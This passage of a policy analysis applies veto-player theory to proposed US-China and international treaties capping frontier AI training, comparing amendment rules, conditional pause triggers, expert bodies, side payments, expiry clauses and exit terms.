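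Leicht expects agreements after crises to be narrow and rushed, and wants experts to prepare simple texts in advance. One example of a narrow agreement is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with a single danger from one country and won support from the United States, China and Russia. It was also fragile, as the United States left it three years later.

Gradual changes in preferences can undo a deal as well as make one possible. Leicht thinks governments will keep revising their view of AI during negotiations, so talks that began over deepfakes could end up being about military power. His example is the EU's AI Act, where political leaders had little reason to honour compromises that technical officials had reached under different priorities. Singer sees a more hopeful possibility in China, whose position may change if its own developers find dangerous behaviour in their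 models.

#### Pressure and payment

Governments can also use threats and rewards to make a veto less attractive. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use a threat they call "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. On the strictness scale, a government with an ideal point of 3 and a status quo of 1 would normally accept nothing above 5. If a threat made refusal worse by the equivalent of one more step from its ideal point, the government would accept anything up to 6. A reward of the same value for signing would have the same effect.

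Pressure works best on states that depend on the country applying it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended that the United States use access to its chips as leverage with other countries. China can retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which many American manufacturers need. A threat could also confirm Chinese suspicions that safety is a pretext for containment, making mistrust worse even as it made a deal more attractive.

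#### Vetoes that nobody uses

Veto player theory assumes that a player blocks any change it dislikes. But a government may accept a change it dislikes because it does not want the blame, expects a favour later or doubts that the text will matter. Russia and the United States, for example, could each have ended the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons by refusing consensus, but both let them continue.

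Counting formal vetoes would overstate how often weak agreements fail. The overstatement would probably be smaller for a cap on frontier training, because a government has more reason to use its veto when it has more to lose.

### Do more signatories help?

Adding countries to an agreement eases some obstacles and worsens others.

| Obstacle | What would ease it | Effect of adding countries |
|---|---|---|
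| Disagreement between veto players | Closer positions, or fewer required consents | Worse, if a new member's position lies outside the existing range |
| Weak incentives | Evidence of danger, payments or penalties | Little, unless new members control something the leaders need |
| Free-riding | Penalties for staying out | Fewer outsiders, but more reason for each member to leave |
| Mistrust | Inspections, and costs for cheating | Fewer places to hide chips, but more sites to inspect |
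| Opposition on principle | A different view of AI's benefits and dangers | Worse in Washington, if the agreement looks like global control |

Wider membership reduces free-riding only if something stops members from leaving. In the ten-country example, a member of a four-country treaty gains 1.5 by leaving, while a member of a ten-country treaty gains 31.5. Penalties for leaving would therefore have to grow as membership grows, and each new member with a veto could object to them.

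A first agreement on frontier AI would gain little from adding many countries, because the United States and China already have most of the computing power. The main exceptions are the chip-making states, whose consent would be worth having even if they demanded weaker inspections in return.

If the limit lasted, more countries would become able to train a forbidden model, and free-riding would be a bigger problem than it is now. Scott Singer (2026) thinks that some protections, such as better security at biological laboratories, will have to be global, but that the United States and China must lay the foundation. Wagman also considers an understanding between the two countries essential but not sufficient, and looks to a broader group such as the G20 to put lasting pressure on countries that break the rules.

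## Which treaty designs reduce the power of a single veto?

The United States and China would each hold a veto over any useful agreement on frontier AI, and no treaty design can remove those vetoes. Design can still determine who else gets a veto, how far apart the veto players' positions are, and which rule applies when one of them refuses a change. But most designs that weaken a veto also give some government a reason not to join.

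### Starting with two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that amendments take effect once the United States and China, the Executive Council's two initial members, both consent. Other parties could recommend changes and sometimes join the council's discussions, but they could not vote.

The order in which governments join affects how much power a single veto has. Suppose rules are scored by strictness, the status quo is 1, two founders want 4 and 7, and a third government wants 2. If all three negotiate together, nothing stricter than 3 can pass, because the third government would prefer the status quo. If the founders first adopt a rule of 5, the third government can only accept it or stay out. It can no longer veto the rule, but it has little reason to sign, since outside the treaty it can follow its own preferred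 rule. To get it to join, the founders would have to offer benefits worth more than three points to it, the gap between 2 and 5, or impose an equivalent penalty for staying out.

Scher and colleagues rely partly on pressure against states that stay outside the treaty. Only parties could own large numbers of AI chips or the equipment to make them. If an outsider went ahead with dangerous development, members would normally try sanctions first. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They justify this as self-defence under the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many international lawyers would deny that training a model is one. The treaty's council would review each action only afterwards. Because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

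According to Scholefield and colleagues, Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international body that would certify whether countries meet safety standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) responds to a proposal by Dario Amodei by objecting that excluding much of the world weakens both verification and legitimacy. A core group that includes China would avoid the most damaging exclusion. But a country that faced sabotage or air strikes under rules it had no vote on could fairly make the same complaint.

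Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route. The United States and China would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. They would then set up secure channels, exchange yearly confidential reports on their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate a cap only after that. The incident channel that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create resembles the second stage.

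Adopting a weak rule first can make a stronger one harder to reach. Suppose three governments prefer rules of strictness 3, 4 and 7, and the current rule is 1. In a single negotiation, they could agree on any rule up to 5. If they adopted a rule of 2 first, the government that prefers 3 would then refuse anything above 4, and once the rule reached 3, it would refuse any increase. Each step brings the existing rule closer to what the least willing government wants. A gradual approach therefore helps only if the early stages change what governments want, for example by showing that inspections work or that a rival keeps its promises.

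### Agreeing on what would trigger a pause

Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree on what to do if the danger becomes clear. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that relies on this. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, loss of control is among the risks that would trigger a pause.

Suppose a government would lose 10 units from a pause but avoid a harm of 40 if the models were dangerous. A government that puts the chance of danger at 5% would reject an immediate pause, because it would lose 10 for an expected benefit of 2. It would promise to pause only if tests revealed danger, because it expects that to happen one time in 20, and it would then lose 10 to avoid a harm of 40. A government that puts the chance at 60% would make the same promise, and would prefer it to an immediate pause if the tests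 were perfect.

Real tests are far from perfect. If they missed half of all dangerous models, the worried government would again prefer an immediate pause. If they wrongly flagged more than about 16% of safe models, the sceptical government would refuse to sign, even if the tests caught every dangerous one. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to an evaluation's prompts can change its result a good deal, and that Britain's AI safety institute has said such tests cannot certify a system as safe.

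The burden of proof determines who benefits from an unclear result. Researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers show that a model is safe. A government that disputes the evidence can keep its developers working under Righetti's approach, whereas a dispute keeps the model on hold under Miotti and Wasil's.

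Somebody also has to declare that the condition has been met. Scholefield and colleagues note that safety institutes may be able to examine only their own country's models in depth, because the work needs access to secrets. They would then have to accept one another's results. An American institute would in effect judge American models and a Chinese one Chinese models, so a government that did not want to pause could still veto the pause by pressuring its own institute.

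Independent audits could limit that problem. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Shih, Song and colleagues think verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026).

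Neither approach removes anyone's veto. If Martin and Kelly are right about the incentives, both governments already want to move in the same direction, and good audits would give them less reason to refuse. But if one government believes it can win the race safely, audits will not change its mind.

### Letting experts change the numbers

MIRI has worked on both the US-China agreement and a draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The two drafts have different procedures for changing their numbers. The second draft's introduction, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describes its thresholds as guesses and suggests that such details might belong outside the treaty. The model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which each country settles the details of its inspections separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

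| What would change | US-China draft | Draft published with the book |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and technical definitions | The technical body decides, unless the US or China vetoes the change | The technical secretariat decides, with a majority of the Executive Council |
| Exemptions from the training limits | The technical body decides, unless the US or China vetoes them | Two thirds of the Executive Council |
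| The main text | The US and China together | Every party, or no objection within 90 days if the council recommends the change |

The book's draft makes numbers much easier to change than principles. Under *Article XIV*, no single state could block a new definition, but any state could block an amendment to the main text. Even if each of 190 parties had only an independent 1% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one would object is about 85%. *Article IV* sets a two-thirds rule for exemptions, so a government cannot exempt a favoured project without broad support. Under the US-China draft, by contrast, the two governments could rewrite the whole text in a day, but either could keep an outdated threshold in force for years.

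Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The experts would have that time to persuade a reluctant government, but either government could still veto a lasting change.

The US-China draft could have reversed the default, so that an emergency change stayed in force until both governments rejected it. Similarly, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that one member demands of another goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. The US-China draft instead requires its council to approve such inspections by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own data centres. Each country could still investigate the other through its own intelligence services.

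Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be allowed only with written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who would be present at the site. The default therefore favours caution, because a veto here stops a model from being built and protects the purpose of the agreement.

Governments also have to appoint the experts. The Executive Council would choose the head of the technical body by consensus, so one government could leave the post empty. The United States used this kind of veto at the World Trade Organization, where it blocked appointments to the appeals body until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear new cases.

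*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends that any AI body have strong technical expertise of its own, because new weapons such as hypersonic missiles forced members to adapt older arms control agreements. Expertise helps the body notice that a threshold is out of date, but the EU's experience suggests that noticing this is often easier than updating the threshold.

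### Signing the framework before the details

According to Scholefield and colleagues, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend a framework convention for AI, with the specific duties set out in later treaties called protocols. Nearly every government can accept a vague framework, and a government that dislikes a later protocol can stay out of it without stopping the others.

The protocols may never come, or may come too late. Villalobos and Maas would list the planned protocols in the framework itself, with dates for negotiating them, and would set up the verification body at the start. Even a quick framework process could be slow for AI. Governments adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two and a half years later. In two and a half years, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall about 16-fold at a rate of threefold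 a year, and nearly 90-fold at sixfold a year.

Finke would therefore reverse the usual order. The first stage would include a binding cap on training compute, and the parties would settle the conditions for lifting it later. This protects against delay but gives up the main attraction of a framework, which is that reluctant governments can sign without committing to much.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposes spreading AI governance among several institutions with different members. A government that refused to join a group on military uses could not then hold up another group that helped poorer countries use AI. This suits issues that governments can handle separately, but it does little for a cap on frontier training, because any group that adopted the cap would still need both the United States and China.

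### Trading one issue for another

A government that dislikes a rule may accept it in return for something else. Suppose the three parties now want 3, 7 and 10, and the existing rule is 4. With each step from 4 towards 7, the party at 3 loses one point and the other two gain one each, so a move to 7 takes three points from the first party and gives the others six between them. If the others can compensate it with chips, trade concessions or money worth between three and six points, all three gain. Beyond 7 the party in the middle also starts to lose, and the party at 10 gains too little to compensate both.

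The NPT is the best-known bargain of this type. Most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and in return could use nuclear power, as Scher explains in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the US-China draft. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* finds that past treaties shared benefits to attract members. For AI, the benefit could be access to approved models or computing power.

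Giving a country thousands of AI chips for signing can make cheating easier, because it could use them to break the agreement. The US-China draft would address this by keeping all large clusters in monitored facilities, but that makes the reward less attractive to a government that wants full control of its own data centres.

Paying a reluctant government to join also gives governments that were ready to sign a reason to hold out, once they see that a veto earns a reward. Russia won concessions before it ratified the Kyoto Protocol, although it stood to gain from the protocol anyway. Negotiators can reduce this incentive by offering the same benefits to every member, at a higher total cost.

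### Setting an end date

An expiry clause changes the reversion point, the rule that applies if negotiations fail. Suppose the parties at 3, 7 and 10 are stuck with a rule of 4, and the agreement expires on a fixed date unless all three renew it. If expiry would leave them with almost no rules, at 1, the party at 3 would accept a new rule of up to 5, as it would if the others could credibly threaten to leave.

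The result depends on who writes the proposal. The parties at 7 and 10 would each propose a rule just below 5. The party at 3 would propose 3, and the others would accept it because they prefer 3 to 1. Expiry can therefore loosen a rule as easily as tighten it.

The clause is a poor gamble for the governments that want stricter rules. The party at 7 gains about one point at best, loses one under the worst negotiated result, and loses three if the talks collapse. Even if it were certain to write the proposal, it should want the clause only if it thought the chance of collapse was below one in four. If each side were equally likely to write the proposal, any risk of collapse would leave the party worse off on average.

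Negotiators could change the reversion point, the rule that applies when the parties fail to agree. The treaty's compute threshold could fall automatically every year unless the parties agreed to stop the decreases. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that fell threefold a year would reach about 4 × 10²³ after three years without another vote. If algorithms improved at the same rate, the treaty would still cover models of roughly the same capability. A government that wanted loose rules would anticipate this and might refuse to sign, but it would find a schedule that kept the rule at its original strength easier to accept than one that made it stricter.

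### When would the limits end?

Finke examined the exit terms of START (the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons), the NPT, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Paris Agreement and several others. Some have an end date, and most explain how a dissatisfied member can leave, but none sets out criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. An AI agreement needs such criteria, because most governments would be giving up large expected benefits and would want to know when they could have them.

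Finke graded seven possible conditions for relaxing a cap. The grades cover accuracy, or how well a condition tracks the real danger, and sovereignty, or how much freedom it leaves each government.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Ease of verifying | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events, judged by each state | Low | Low | High | Medium |
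| No AI incidents for some time | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a later body writes | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

As a condition for relaxing a treaty's cap, progress on safety scores best on accuracy, which Finke considers the most important criterion, but nobody has found a reliable way to define such progress. One option is to require a capable model that resists attempts to make it produce harmful answers. Finke cites a developer's trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours on one system and none defeated its safeguards on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its cap too soon.

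Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

Requiring governments' approval protects them from an organisation that turns out to be too strict or too lax, but it also gives each of them a veto. A government that came to want a rule of 2 would prefer almost no rules, at 1, to a rule of 4. It could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to lapse. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen subset of the parties might be enough. The NPT has a stronger safeguard. Its text let a majority of the parties decide on its extension after 25 years, and in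 1995 they made it permanent.

A member could also leave early because of extraordinary events. Finke's four-month notice period is at the 28th percentile of the agreements that Koremenos and Nau compared, while the US-China draft requires 12 months. During that time the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and afterwards it would still face the threat of sabotage or attack. Such terms might bind a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China giving up its data centres because a treaty it was leaving required it to.

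### Easy entry, easy updating and credible promises

Before signing a treaty, a hesitant government wants a veto over later changes and the right to withdraw. Its partners would prefer that it had neither, because a veto makes the rules hard to update and a right to withdraw makes its promise less believable.

| What a member can do | Is it easy to join? | Is it easy to update the rules? | Can others rely on it to stay? | Example |
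|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto changes and leave quickly | Yes | No | No | Finke's terms |
| Veto changes but not leave quickly | Fairly | No | Yes | The US and China under the US-China draft |
| Leave fairly quickly but not veto changes | Yes | Yes | No | Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol |
| Neither | No | Yes | Yes | All other members of the US-China draft |

The two superpowers would almost certainly insist on keeping their vetoes, so an agreement between them would be hard to update by voting. Rules that tighten automatically would help most, because the superpowers would have to consent only once, at the start. An expert body with temporary powers would help less, and an expiry clause could easily make things worse.

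Whether members can rely on one another to stay depends partly on countries outside the agreement. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider could catch up. Bringing in the chip-making states would therefore make the superpowers' promises more credible, since neither would need to be able to leave quickly in case an outsider caught up. The chip-making states would probably ask for a say over inspections in return, and if they got it as full members of the council, each would have a veto.
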